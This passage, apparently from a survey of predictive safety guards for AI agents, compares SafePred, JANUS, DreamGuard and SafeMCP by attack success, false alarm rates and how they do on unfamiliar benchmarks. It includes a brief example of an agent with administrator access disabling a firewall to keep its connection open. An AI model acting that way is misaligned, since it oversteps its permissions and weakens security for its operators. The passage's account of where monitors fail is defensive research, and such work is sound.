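Remote services are harder to isolate because, as *Planarian* (2026) notes, the service itself must support separate branches. A copied desktop connected to a real mail server would send a real email during the test. If the guard cut the connection, the test would show an error instead of the email's effect. A language model's guess is still useful here, because the model can at least predict that the email will reach the wrong person.

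### What better predictors might change

Designers of predictive guards can reasonably reply that compulsory checks improved safety for every agent in the digital workflows, which are closer than household chores to what SafePred was built for. They can also point out that Zhao and colleagues mostly used general-purpose models as predictors. Replacing Qwen's predictor with Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gave safety gains of about 3 to 4 points, with slightly lower completion, but neither model was specialized for predicting harm.

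Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained such a specialist. Their model first summarises what is likely to happen next and then judges whether the agent should continue. Training rewarded summaries for matching what happened and for leading to a correct safety judgement. On average across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time without this training in prediction and 7.2% with it. In the one benchmark that measured harmless work, the agent completed as many tasks with this guard as without one.

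When Xiong and colleagues removed the second part of the reward and rewarded summaries only for resembling the real future, attacks succeeded about twice as often. A summary can match most of the future closely and still omit the one event that matters for safety.

They also gave the judge a summary of the true future, which no working guard could have. Attacks still succeeded 5.2% of the time, so for this judge, perfect summaries would remove only about a quarter of the remaining successful attacks. Preventing the rest would require better judgement or a better way of intervening, which supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between predicting an outcome and acting on the prediction.

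DreamGuard speeds up these checks by using a small network that produces risk scores instead of a written forecast. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. It can also hold an action when evidence of danger has built up over several steps. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually developing risks, it intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which was not in its training data, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones.

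In the same study, SafePred caught only 37.0% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and raised false alarms in 44.4% of the safe ones. Both guards therefore did much worse on at least one unfamiliar benchmark than on the one where their designers reported their best results. Operators would need to test a guard on the tasks their own agents perform.

A guard can also act on a prediction without relying on the agent to understand it. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the state after each action, then removes tools dangerous in that state. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access might disable a firewall to keep its connection open. If the guard removes the tool for disabling the firewall, the agent can open only the port it needs. The guard also blocks actions that it predicts will lead directly to an unsafe state. Removing tools avoids some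 failed proposals and revisions, but a wrong prediction can remove a tool that the agent needs to finish the job.
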